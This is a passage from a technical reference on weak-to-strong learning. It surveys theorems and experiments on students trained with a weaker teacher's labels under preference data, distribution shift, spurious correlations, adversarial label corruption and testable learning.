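The guarantee limits the damage from flipped comparisons but does not prove that dropping comparisons helps. Without any defence, the gradient error is at most the sum of the K largest shifts divided by N. The explicit bound for the trimmed data contains the same sum plus further positive terms. In the experiments, trimming helped most when the flipped comparisons were those with the largest shifts. The guarantee also uses the unflipped human choices as its standard, so any bias in those choices remains.

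### Weak-to-strong theorems for preference data

None of the theorems in this reference directly guarantees a gain for a student that learns from a weaker teacher's comparisons. The general theorems can be applied by treating each pair of answers as a single example. The expansion theorem of Lang and colleagues then bounds how often the student picks the wrong answer, as long as a right answer exists. The misfit theorem is harder to apply because Bradley–Terry models, like other logistic classifiers, do not form a convex class. Hidden context can also violate realizability, because there may be no single reward function that reproduces the true vote shares.

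Several results come closer. Awano and Suzuki study reward models, but their teacher supplies numerical scores, so no choice model is involved. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, bound a student's reward error in training pipelines that use preference data:

student's error ≤ (√teacher's error + √misfit)².

The bound is never below the teacher's error, so it cannot show that the student outperforms the teacher. With a teacher error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.08, it allows a student error of up to 0.69. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) proves a guarantee for DPO, but assumes that a lower preference loss goes with better performance, which is much of what one would want to prove.

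The closest result is a theorem by Geng and colleagues, which uses two teachers of unequal accuracy and trains the student to prefer the better teacher's label to the other's on every example. Each step moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, this also moves the student towards the truth, even when it starts out better than both teachers. In their example, the student has an accuracy of 80% and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers improve the student.

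The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs and a linear ground truth. It does not need a Bradley–Terry model of human choice, because one only has to know which teacher is better overall, without comparing individual labels. The same idea worked on language models. Geng and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model to prefer a three-billion-parameter model's answers to those of a smaller model. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 62.9 when GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-4o's choices differed from the size-based labels on about a fifth of the pairs.

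The theorem is more sensitive to shared errors. In the example with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, the guarantee fails when the cosine similarity between the better teacher's error direction and the student's exceeds about 0.25, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. This threshold is this reference's own calculation and assumes that the worse teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's. If the worse teacher shares the student's errors instead, the student improves faster, because training pushes it away from those errors.

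## When the student is used on different data

Nearly all the theorems so far measure the student's error on the population that supplied the weakly labeled examples. The recent paper *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains and tests its student on the same distribution of inputs. In practice, the student is usually used on a different population, because people label the examples they can judge and want the student for the ones they can't. New kinds of examples also appear after training ends.

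Three different things can change:

- The mix of inputs changes, but every input keeps its correct answer. A student trained mostly on short film reviews may later have to classify long ones.
- The teacher's errors change because it labels unfamiliar data. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who misreads scans from a different machine.
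- A misleading feature stops tracking the label. If nearly every cow in the training photos stands in a pasture, a student can recognise cows by the grass, which fails for a cow on a beach.

A change in the teacher's errors does not by itself violate the same-population assumption. The misfit theorem allows any teacher, so it still applies if the student is used on the kind of data the teacher labelled, although the guaranteed gain may be small.

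### How much the error can grow

Let κ be the largest factor by which any kind of example becomes more common in use. The examples a student gets wrong are themselves a kind of example, so their share cannot grow by more than κ:

error in use ≤ κ × error on the population that supplied the weak labels.

Suppose long reviews make up 10% of that population and 40% of the reviews in use, and nothing else changes. Then κ is 4, and a student with an error of 5% could have an error of up to 20%. This happens if it gets half of the long reviews wrong and all the short ones right. Knowing the error for each length removes the guesswork. If the student errs on 4% of short reviews and 14% of long ones, its error rises from 5% to 8%. (The calculations for hypothetical cases in this section are this reference's own.)

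The bound doesn't cover kinds of example that are missing from the training data. If 10% of the reviews in use are in Spanish and the training data contained none, the student may get all of them wrong, which would raise the 20% above to 30%. The expansion theorem can bound errors on examples the teacher left unlabelled, but only through their labelled neighbours.

The student's gain over the teacher is much more sensitive to a change in the data than its error is. In the first section's example, the student corrects the teacher on 10% of reviews and adds a mistake on 5%, for a gain of 5 points. On different data, the corrections may be rarer and the added mistakes more common. A gain of g is guaranteed to stay positive only while κ is below 1/(1 − g), which is about 1.05 here. At that value, corrections and added mistakes could each make up 5.3% of reviews, leaving no gain. If we also assume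 that no kind of review becomes rarer by more than a factor of κ, the limit on κ in this example rises to √2, or about 1.41.

One can estimate κ without labels by comparing inputs from the two populations. But almost every long text is unique, so one has to group the inputs first, and the mix of inputs within a group may also differ between the populations.

### Misleading features

When a feature is misleading, the student's mistakes are likely to fall on the examples that become more common in the new data. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analyse a case with a majority group, such as cows in pastures and camels in deserts, and a minority group with unusual backgrounds. The minority makes up a share *a* of the teacher's training data, *b* of the examples the teacher labels for the student, and *t* of the test data.

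Their formulas are simplest when teacher and student represent the background in unrelated ways and there are plenty of weak labels. Up to a common factor,

teacher's error = k + D(t − a)²,

student's error = 1 + D(b − a)².

Here k is one more than the number of background features that the teacher uses in its predictions, and D measures how clearly the background separates the two groups. The teacher does badly when the test data have a different mix of groups from its training data. The student does not use the teacher's background features, but it learns the average error they cause on its training examples. That error grows with the difference between a and b.

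If the test data are balanced (t = 0.5), a is 0.4, k is 2 and D is 25, the teacher's error is 2.25. The student's error is 1 if the minority share in its own data is also 40%, 2 if it is 20%, and 3.25 if it is 10%. The breakdown value is about 18%. Liu and colleagues point out that with a = 0.4 and b = 0.1, the student does worse than its teacher whenever D exceeds 12.5(k − 1), however many weak labels it gets.

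If a and b are equal and there are enough weak labels, the student always improves on its teacher. Balancing only the student's data can therefore reduce the gain. A teacher that has seen few minority examples labels them badly, and balancing the data gives the student more of these bad labels.

The same pattern appeared on four image datasets, including one of land and water birds against matching or mismatched backgrounds. When the teacher learned from balanced data, students gained more as the minority share in their own data rose towards one half. When the teacher learned from the original unbalanced data, students gained on average if their own data were equally unbalanced, but this gain shrank as their data became more balanced.

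The theory assumes that both models can represent the truth, so both errors shrink as the teacher gets more true labels. It doesn't cover a teacher that cannot recognise a cow without grass, whose error would remain however many true labels it got.

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for mismatched shares. After ordinary weak training, they retrain the student on only the examples where it is most confident, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the teacher less than usual. This raised average accuracy on the four datasets by 4% to 12% over ordinary weak training. These figures do not compare the student with its teacher, so they do not show how often the remedy takes a student from doing worse than its teacher to doing better.

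The remedy needs no extra labels, not even group labels, but it relies on the student's confidence being informative. When the teacher was biased and the student's data were balanced, the examples the student was confident about included fewer from the minority, which brought b closer to a. Retraining on all the examples instead gave accuracy 3 to 5 points lower. In that setting, the remedy works partly by discarding minority examples that the teacher labels badly.

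### Teachers on unfamiliar data

Jeon and colleagues tested what happens when the teacher labels data unlike its own training data. The teacher, an AlexNet trained on ordinary photos, labelled corrupted photos for a stronger pretrained student. There were 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, frost and digital noise. The student was trained and tested on the same kind of corruption, so only the teacher was used on unfamiliar data.

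On uncorrupted photos, PGR was 74%. The student's accuracy, averaged over two set-ups, was below its teacher's on 11 of the 19 corruptions. Students fell below the teacher on 6 corruptions with AlexNet as published and on 14 with versions whose last layer the researchers had retrained. Most of the losses were under two percentage points. In all 11 cases, the teacher was right on less than a quarter of the photos, so its most common answer for a given kind of photo may often have been wrong.

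Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first trains on examples where all the teachers agree. RAVEN then alternates between fitting the student to a weighted average of the teachers' labels and giving more weight to the teachers whose labels best match the student's predictions. The table shows the PGR on data unlike the teachers' training data.

| Task | One teacher | Plain average of three | RAVEN with three |
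|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, tumour and satellite images (average) | 2% | 10% | 16% |
| Amazon reviews, Llama student | 11% | 7% | 75% |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen student (7 billion parameters) | 30% | 29% | 86% |
| Medical exam questions, Meditron-70B student | 18% | 4% | 19% |
| Harmlessness, from teachers trained on helpfulness | 22% | 41% | 59% |

The high figures for Amazon reviews correspond to gains of 3 to 4 points, because the teachers were already within 5 points of the ceiling. On the corrupted photos with retrained teachers, RAVEN reduced the number of losses from 14 to 2, but it recovered at most about 5% of the gap on 17 of the 19 corruptions.

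RAVEN needs several teachers whose errors differ. Jeon and colleagues set aside a tenth of the new image data to choose its settings. RAVEN usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, even though it was not given any teacher's accuracy. Their explanation for this assumes that the teachers' combined answer tends to match the best teacher's. If most teachers make the same systematic error on the new data, RAVEN would favour those teachers. Most of the experiments used teachers that differed only in their random starting values, which Jeon and colleagues say may not capture how human annotators differ.

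### Learning when to believe the teacher

Another approach is to predict which of the teacher's labels are right. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a dataset with known answers to train a small network that does this from the teacher's internal activations at the end of its answer. The network then scores the teacher's labels on a new dataset, and the student trains only on the highest-scoring ones.

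The experiments used general-knowledge questions, competition mathematics and chess puzzles. For the first two, the network trained on one benchmark and scored labels on others. For chess, both sets of puzzles came from the same collection. The table gives accuracies in percent. All three kinds of label had the same number of training examples.

| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
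|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
| Chess, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

The knowledge and mathematics students were better than their teachers before any training, so beating the teacher afterward is weak evidence that training helped. The filter helped OLMo2 most on knowledge questions, where training on random weak labels had produced almost no improvement. In chess, one student did better with trusted labels than with true ones, while the other still did 13 points worse.

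The method needs a labelled dataset with the same format as the new task. One way to test the scores is to measure how often a random right label scores higher than a random wrong one, where guessing gives 50%. With the Qwen teacher, a network trained on one set of multiple-choice questions scored the right label higher 92% of the time on average when tested on other sets, but only 76% of the time on SocialIQA, a dataset about social situations. A network trained on chess scored the right label higher 56% of the time on multiple-choice questions.

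The method also needs the teacher's activations, which a human supervisor can't supply, and someone has to decide how many labels to keep. For the knowledge questions, Uzunoğlu and colleagues used the true answers to count how many labels the teacher had got right, then kept that many, up to 2,000.

They suggest using a small set of clean labels from the new task to choose a cut-off. For each possible cut-off, their rule takes the share of wrong labels among the n clean examples that score above it and adds a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). It then picks the lowest cut-off at which the total is below a target. For a cut-off fixed in advance, the true error rate exceeds this total with probability at most δ. In their test with a 10% target, the rule kept 16% of the labels and met the target. Certifying a 10% error rate at 95% confidence takes about 150 clean examples above the cut-off even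 if none of their labels are wrong, and about 600 if 5% are. The margin doesn't correct for trying many cut-offs, and it applies only to data like the clean examples.

Filtering also shifts the training distribution. The trusted chess puzzles were easier than average, so the student trained on easier puzzles than it faced in the test. In the density bound, the filter lowers the rate of wrong labels but raises κ, and the training data no longer covers any kind of example that the filter removes completely. To isolate the effect of the easier mix, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose puzzles at random with the same spread of difficulty as the trusted ones. Compared with ordinary random selection, this raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter student from 27.0% to 29.7% but lowered the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter student from 38.1% to 35.9%.

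### From easy examples to hard ones

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) reported that a model shown third-grade questions with answers did almost as well on college questions as one shown college questions. If easy examples could replace hard ones in training, it would matter less that people label only what they can judge.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much weaker transfer. They used the answers of thousands of language models to rank the questions in six datasets by difficulty, and divided each dataset into ten levels. They then trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training.

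Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure difficulty. Kordi and colleagues found that questions people consider hard are often not hard for models. The number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models in one mathematics dataset and −0.08 in another. Questions that are easy for people may therefore cover much of the range of difficulty for models, which would make κ smaller than a human labeller would think. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 2024 study also used some model-based measures. Both studies trained on true labels, so neither shows what happens when the easy labels contain a teacher's mistakes.

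Easy examples may also fail to show the student which feature matters. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations to recognise true comparisons between two numbers, then used it to judge solutions to mathematical word problems. They also tested methods that use no labels. All the methods got worse when one of the two solutions being compared had a conspicuous but irrelevant feature, such as a remark that someone agreed with it. On political statements from a fact-checking site, most methods picked up the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether the statement was true. Combining labels on easy examples with the label-free methods helped only in some cases.

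## When a fraction of the data is corrupted

Every result so far describes where the teacher's errors fall or how the data change. Robust statistics limits only the share of bad data and lets that share be anything at all, as if an adversary had chosen it. This gives a stress test for weak-to-strong guarantees, because it shows how much arbitrary corruption a promised gain can absorb. (The calculations for hypothetical data in this section are this reference's own.)

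### What the adversary may change

Let ε be the share of corrupted examples. The main models differ in what the adversary sees and what it can alter.

| Model | What the adversary can do |
|---|---|
| Huber contamination | Mixes in a share ε of arbitrary examples without seeing the clean ones |
| Adversarial label changes | Chooses a share ε of the examples and changes their labels, but not their inputs |
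| Malicious noise | Gets a random share ε of the examples and replaces both inputs and labels |
| Nasty noise | Sees the whole sample, chooses a share ε and replaces both inputs and labels |

If the data are film reviews, Huber's adversary adds spam. The label adversary mislabels the sarcastic reviews. The nasty adversary can replace every sarcastic review with a fabricated one, leaving the student no real examples of sarcasm to train on.

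In all these models, some error remains however much data there is. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, explain why for the simplest task, estimating a mean. If two Gaussian distributions have slightly different means, Huber's adversary can add different contamination to each so that the two mixtures are identical. No amount of data then shows which mean is the true one. For this reason, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic" from a practical perspective.

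The size of the unavoidable error depends on how the clean data are distributed. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, it is proportional to ε for Gaussian data, to ε√log(1/ε) for data whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's, and to √ε if we know only that the variance is bounded. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, these errors are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations. Heavier tails make the adversary's corruptions harder to detect, because a few extreme values could be genuine.

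### Breakdown points and breakdown values

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can carry its estimate arbitrarily far away. *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) puts the breakdown point of least squares at one example out of n, which approaches 0% as n grows. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, which is the best possible because nobody can tell the good part of a sample from the bad once the bad part is larger.

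Rousseeuw's own method minimises the median of the squared errors instead of their sum, and also reaches 50%. He tried it on 30 points scattered around a line with slope 1, plus a cluster of 20 bad points. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47, and his method gave 0.97.

A conclusion can fail at a much lower level of contamination than the breakdown point of the estimator behind it. Suppose the median of some Gaussian data is 0.1 standard deviations above zero, and we conclude that the true mean is positive. Huber contamination of 7.4% could produce that median when the true mean is zero. The breakdown value of the conclusion is therefore 7.4%, although the median's breakdown point is 50%.

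The breakdown point and the breakdown value are connected by a concept from classical statistics called the "maxbias", which is the largest error that contamination of a given size can cause in an estimator. *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) mentions it as an example of what the breakdown point alone leaves out. The breakdown point is the ε at which the maxbias becomes infinite, and the breakdown value is the ε at which it is large enough to overturn the conclusion. If a student's labels and answers are limited to a fixed range, its error can never be infinite, so it has no breakdown point below 100%, but it can still lose its advantage over the teacher at a very small ε.

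### How far changed labels can move a student

For numerical tasks, we can bound the damage with the projection argument behind the misfit inequality. As before, w is the teacher's function and s is the student, the member of a convex class closest to w. All labels lie between −B and B. The adversary changes a fraction ε of the labels, which turns w into w′ and s into s′.

1. No label moves by more than 2B, and only a share ε of them move. The average squared change is at most 4B²ε, so ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 2B√ε.
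2. Seen from s, the directions to w and to any other member of the class are at least a right angle apart. This gives (w − s, s′ − s) ≤ 0 and, with the roles exchanged, (w′ − s′, s − s′) ≤ 0.
3. Adding these and rearranging leaves ‖s′ − s‖² ≤ (w′ − w, s′ − s).
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most ‖w′ − w‖ × ‖s′ − s‖. Therefore ‖s′ − s‖ ≤ ‖w′ − w‖ ≤ 2B√ε.

Projecting onto a convex class never increases distances, so the student's predictions change by no more than the labels did. The student's root-mean-square error rises by at most 2B√ε, whether or not the class contains the true function.

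Suppose B is 1, the teacher's root-mean-square error is 0.3 and the student's is 0.2. The student's guaranteed advantage over the original teacher disappears when 2√ε = 0.1, or ε = 0.25%, which is 25 labels in 10,000. The bound and this breakdown value are this reference's own calculations, and both describe a worst case. If we treat the corrupted labels as the teacher instead, the misfit inequality still applies, and the student does at least as well as those labels, provided its class contains the truth.

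The worst case occurs only if the student can follow the changed labels closely and the resulting shift points in the same direction as the student's existing error. If the shift is unrelated to that error, their squares add instead of their sizes. The table gives the share of changed labels that removes the advantage in each case.

| Student's class | Shift adds to the existing error | Shift is unrelated to it |
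|---|---|---|
| Any convex class | 0.25% | 1.25% |
| Linear functions of Gaussian features | 1.9% | 4.7% |
| A single answer for all inputs | 5% | 11% |

A linear student's answers are harder for an adversary to change because the student cannot change its answers on a few inputs without changing them on others. The adversary does best by changing labels far out along one direction, where each label has the most influence. Gaussian data contain few such examples, and for a linear student, assuming Gaussian features raises the breakdown value about sevenfold in the worst case.

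### Why corrupted inputs are worse

The proof measures every distance as an average over the inputs. An adversary who can change the inputs changes that average, so the bound no longer holds.

If 1,000 examples have inputs with a variance of 1 and labels equal to their inputs, the right slope is 1. Replacing one example with an input of 1,000 and a label of −1 moves the least-squares slope to almost exactly 0, because the true line has a squared error of about a million on that example, while answering 0 everywhere has a total squared error of only about 1,000. More data does not help, since one input of a million has the same effect on a million examples. If the label can be extreme as well, an adversary can produce any slope. For example, a label of −5,000 at the input of 1,000 gives a slope of about −5. The breakdown value is therefore zero.

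Minimising the absolute error instead of the squared error protects against extreme labels but, as Rousseeuw points out, not against extreme inputs. Clipping the features helps more. In the same example, if no feature can exceed 5, placing 1% of the data points at 5 with a label of −1 lowers the slope to 0.76.

The appropriate noise model for weak-to-strong learning depends on who supplies the inputs. A developer who picks the examples and only asks the teacher for labels has to worry about label errors. If strangers can contribute examples, as with text collected from the web, nasty noise is the safer assumption.

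### What robust learners can promise

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) determines the lowest worst-case error achievable in binary classification. The table applies its formulas to 15% corruption and assumes that the clean labels come from a function in a known class. A randomised classifier may answer "positive with probability 0.5", while a deterministic one must choose one class for each input.

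| Corruption | Best deterministic classifier | Best randomised classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | ε/(1 − ε) = 17.6% | Half of that, 8.8% |
| Label changes only | 2ε = 30% | ε = 15% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of clean inputs unknown | 2ε = 30% | 1.5ε = 22.5% |
| Nasty noise, distribution of clean inputs known | 2ε = 30% | ε = 15% |

The 2ε arises because an adversary can make two possible truths indistinguishable. For example, the two may differ on one input that makes up 30% of the data, and the adversary can make half of that input's labels positive and half negative. A deterministic classifier must give the input a single label, so it is wrong on the whole 30% under one of the two truths. A randomised classifier that guesses is wrong on 15% on average under either. Blanc shows that without such heavily repeated inputs, a deterministic classifier can do about as well as a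 randomised one.

The second row implies that if we treat all of a teacher's mistakes as corruption, the best possible guarantee for the student is the teacher's own error rate, so weak-to-strong learning has no guaranteed gain, whatever algorithm the student uses. In the trap above, the teacher is wrong on 15% of examples under either truth. Any student's errors under the two truths add up to at least 30%, so the student is wrong on at least 15% under at least one of them. A guaranteed gain requires assumptions about the structure of the mistakes, such as those in the earlier sections. Contamination can then cover the small share of mistakes that don't fit those assumptions.

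Malicious noise allows a lower error than nasty noise because chance decides which examples the adversary can corrupt. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, studied how much this matters for efficient algorithms. If an algorithm must work for every distribution of inputs, any class that is efficiently learnable under malicious noise is also efficiently learnable under nasty noise, with a somewhat larger error. If the distribution is fixed, the noise rates that efficient algorithms can tolerate may differ between the two noise models by an arbitrarily large factor, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

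Efficient robust learners usually remove suspicious examples. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination*, assume the distribution of clean inputs is known. Their algorithm looks for a low-degree polynomial whose average over the training inputs is far from what that distribution allows. It removes the inputs on which the polynomial is largest, and repeats until it finds no more such polynomials. Then it fits a polynomial to the remaining labels and uses that polynomial's sign as the classifier. Some corrupted examples survive, but they cannot change the fit much. The final error is at most 2ε plus a margin θ that the user chooses.

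*Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026) lowered this to ε + θ with a randomised classifier. For each candidate truth, the method estimates how much corruption would be needed to produce the observed data. It then finds a classifier whose error against each candidate exceeds the corresponding estimate by at most θ. The method also needs a separate sample of uncorrupted, unlabelled inputs, which a developer can often supply.

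Both methods depend on inputs that are Gaussian or similarly regular, partly because an extreme input is suspicious only if clean data rarely contain one. The methods also need regularity to run efficiently. Even for halfspaces, classifiers that split the inputs with a flat boundary, researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can handle adversarial label errors under every distribution. Under regular distributions, low-degree polynomials, which are easy to fit, approximate halfspaces well. Both papers assume hypercontractivity, which roughly means that low-degree polynomials of the inputs rarely take values far above their typical size. Gaussian features satisfy this condition, and so do independent features that are each +1 or −1.

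The fastest methods also rely on the fact that few Gaussian inputs lie very close to any given boundary, which can fail for yes-or-no features. Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, gave the first such method for uniformly distributed yes-or-no features, but its guarantee is weak. For label changes, the error bound they prove grows as the noise rate to the power 1/25, so guaranteeing an error of at most 10% would need a noise rate of about 10⁻²⁵, ignoring constants. They say the exponent can perhaps be improved.

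The methods with better guarantees are slow. To learn a halfspace from d Gaussian features, the algorithm of Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues takes a number of steps that grows roughly as d^(1/θ²), where θ is the margin. For a margin of 10%, the exponent is of order 100.

Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues also allow heavy contamination, in which the adversary can add more examples than there were clean ones. Let Q be the size of the whole dataset divided by the number of clean examples. The student's error on clean data is at most Q times the lowest error that any function in the class achieves on the whole dataset, plus θ. For example, if an adversary adds 1,000 examples to 1,000 clean ones, and the best function misclassifies 5% of the 2,000, then Q is 2 and the bound is 10% + θ. An advantage of this bound is that it depends only on Q and on how well a function fits all the data, which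 we can observe without knowing which examples are clean. The bound is only useful when most of the added labels agree with some function that also fits the clean data. The adversary can only add examples, and the computation is harder than with a small corrupted share. For some classes, learning takes exponentially many examples.

### Algorithms that check their own assumptions

If a guarantee needs Gaussian inputs, the obvious precaution is to test for them. But no finite sample can confirm that high-dimensional data are Gaussian, because some other distribution could always have produced the same sample. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, found a way around this, now called testable learning. The algorithm either rejects the data or returns a classifier, under two requirements:

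- If it returns a classifier, the classifier's error is, with high probability, within θ of the lowest in its class, whatever the distribution of the inputs.
- If the inputs really are Gaussian, it probably does not reject them.

The algorithm may accept data that are not Gaussian, as long as the classifier is still good. The tester is for halfspaces with n features.

1. For each feature, estimate how often its value exceeds a large threshold. Reject the data if this happens too often for any feature.
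2. Draw new examples and discard any with a feature beyond the threshold.
3. Compute the average of every product of features up to a certain degree, and compare it with the value for a standard Gaussian. For example, the average of x₁² should be 1, the average of x₁⁴ should be 3, and the average of x₁x₂ should be 0. Reject the data if any average is off by more than a tiny tolerance.
4. Otherwise accept the data, and let the learner fit a low-degree polynomial to the labels.

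If all these averages match, then in every direction the inputs have few extreme values and do not cluster at any one point. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that these two properties are enough for a low-degree polynomial to approximate any halfspace. The learner used the Gaussian assumption only to guarantee this approximation, so the inputs do not have to be Gaussian.

At θ = 0.1, the formula for the degree in step 3 gives about 281,000, so the tester would have to check products of up to 281,000 factors. The running time grows roughly as n to the power 1/θ⁴, and later work reduced the exponent to 1/θ². For some other classes, testing takes far longer than learning. Learning convex sets from Gaussian inputs takes about n^√n steps for a fixed θ, but any algorithm that also tests the assumption needs a number of steps exponential in n.

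If the classifier disagrees with 25% of fresh labels, we can't tell from that error rate alone whether the learner failed because the inputs were not Gaussian or whether no halfspace does better.

In *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces*, Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023) made testing much faster. Their algorithm first finds a candidate boundary and then checks the inputs mainly in a narrow band around it, so its running time is polynomial in the number of features and 1/θ. Its classifier's error may be a constant multiple of the lowest possible when label errors are arbitrary, but is within θ of the lowest possible when each label's probability of being wrong depends on the input and stays below one half.

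This difference determines whether testable learning can support a weak-to-strong guarantee, because the certificate concerns agreement with the labels supplied, which here come from the teacher. Suppose the truth is a halfspace and the teacher errs on 15% of examples. A certified student disagrees with the teacher on at most 15% + θ, so its true error could be as high as 30% + θ. But if the teacher's chance of error is at most 40% on every example, and θ = 1%, the result of Menon and colleagues on excess error limits the student's true error to 5%. The student is then guaranteed to improve on any teacher that is wrong more than 5% of the time. The algorithm checks the inputs itself, but the 40% limit still needs a separate justification.

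Newer work relaxes the requirements. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues gave efficient algorithms that are also guaranteed to accept data that are only close to the target distribution, which matters because real data are never exactly Gaussian. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) sketches an extension to data with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, show how to return a halfspace instead of a polynomial-based classifier if the learner can request a label for any input. This demands a lot of a human supervisor, but a teacher model can easily label many inputs that the learner makes up.

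*Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026) argues that algorithms in general should either give a correct answer or throw a "Tantrum", and should never throw one when their assumptions hold. It notes that such methods now exist for distribution shift and for assumptions about label noise. But a noise tester cannot detect a group in which most labels are wrong if a function in the class fits those labels.

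### Correct labels that still do harm

Even correctly labelled additions can break a guarantee if someone chooses them after looking at the data. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions*, Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty (2026) start with n independent examples and let an adversary who has seen them add more, all with correct labels. The student's error is still measured only on the original population.

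The one-inclusion graph algorithm has close to the best possible error on independent data, but with these additions it can be wrong a quarter of the time, even for a very simple class and however large n is. It relies on every training example being equally likely to have been the test example, and the additions make that false. Methods that take a majority vote of classifiers trained on parts of the data are less affected. Their error can rise by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n, and for the best-known ones a constant number of added examples is enough to cause this.

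Choosing a function that fits all the data keeps its usual guarantee, however many examples the adversary adds. The labels are correct, so the true function always fits perfectly, and any function that is wrong on much of the population will probably fail on some of the original examples. If the adversary has to choose its examples without seeing the data, the one-inclusion graph algorithm keeps its guarantee too.

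Developers routinely do something similar when they look at a dataset and select more examples to fill its gaps. The result is reassuring about students that simply fit their labels, but only if the added labels are correct. A weak teacher gets some labels wrong, and the true function may then fit the data worse than a false one.

### Does contamination describe human error?

Contamination bounds are informative when corruption is rare, but human labellers often make mistakes. In Wei and colleagues' CIFAR-10N dataset, single workers mislabelled about 18% of the images. At ε = 18% and B = 1, the bound 2B√ε is 0.85, far larger than any gain one could hope to preserve.

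The worst case is also much worse than what happens with labels made by people. In the deliberately bad label set for the same dataset, 40% of the labels are wrong. A deterministic student trained on them could have an error of up to 80%, but Zhu and colleagues' linear student had an error of only 4.3%.

The models do capture one feature of human mistakes, which is that they do not fall on random examples. Horváth, Sintorn and Singh (2026), in *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination*, study the effect of keeping only the training examples that are hardest for a network to predict. They flipped 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10 at random and kept a quarter of the images. A network trained on a random quarter reached 81.8% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 27.5% when they kept the quarter on which a briefly trained network made the largest errors. Wrong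 labels are hard to predict, so this quarter contained a disproportionate share of them. Human labeling errors in CIFAR-10N caused a similar collapse.

Ambiguous labels behaved differently. On Food-101, a collection of food photos, selecting hard examples scored only 5 to 8 points lower than random selection. Contamination models assume that each example has a correct label, which the adversary overwrites. This assumption fits errors from a worker who clicks at random or a bug that swaps two columns, but not disagreement between two people who reasonably prefer different answers.

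A more realistic approach is to describe the common, patterned errors explicitly and use contamination only for the remaining errors. The earlier teacher mislabels 10% of a large group and 60% of a small one, and its flexible student gains 5 points. If an adversary can change a further share ε of the labels, its best plan is to pick part of the large group and raise the share of wrong labels there from 10% to just over half, which takes about 40 changes per 100 examples. The student's error then rises by 2.5ε, which cancels the 5-point gain at ε = 2%. If the teacher's error rate in the attacked part were 30%, the adversary would need only about 20 changes per 100 examples, so the same number of changes would raise the student's error twice as much.

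## What can be concluded without the assumptions

Without clean labels, researchers can check few of the assumptions in the earlier sections. They can instead drop an unsupported assumption and report every value of the gain that the data still allow. Econometricians call this partial identification, and the reported values are the identified set from the first section. The set is often wide, but researchers can use it to see which missing fact would settle the question.

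### Ranges instead of single numbers

The simplest example is a survey that some people don't answer. If 80% of people respond and 60% of them say yes, then between 48% and 68% of everyone would say yes, depending on the missing answers. A larger survey doesn't narrow this range, because it also has more missing answers. If we assume that the people who didn't respond would have answered like those who did, we get exactly 60%. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off that Manski (2026) calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*.

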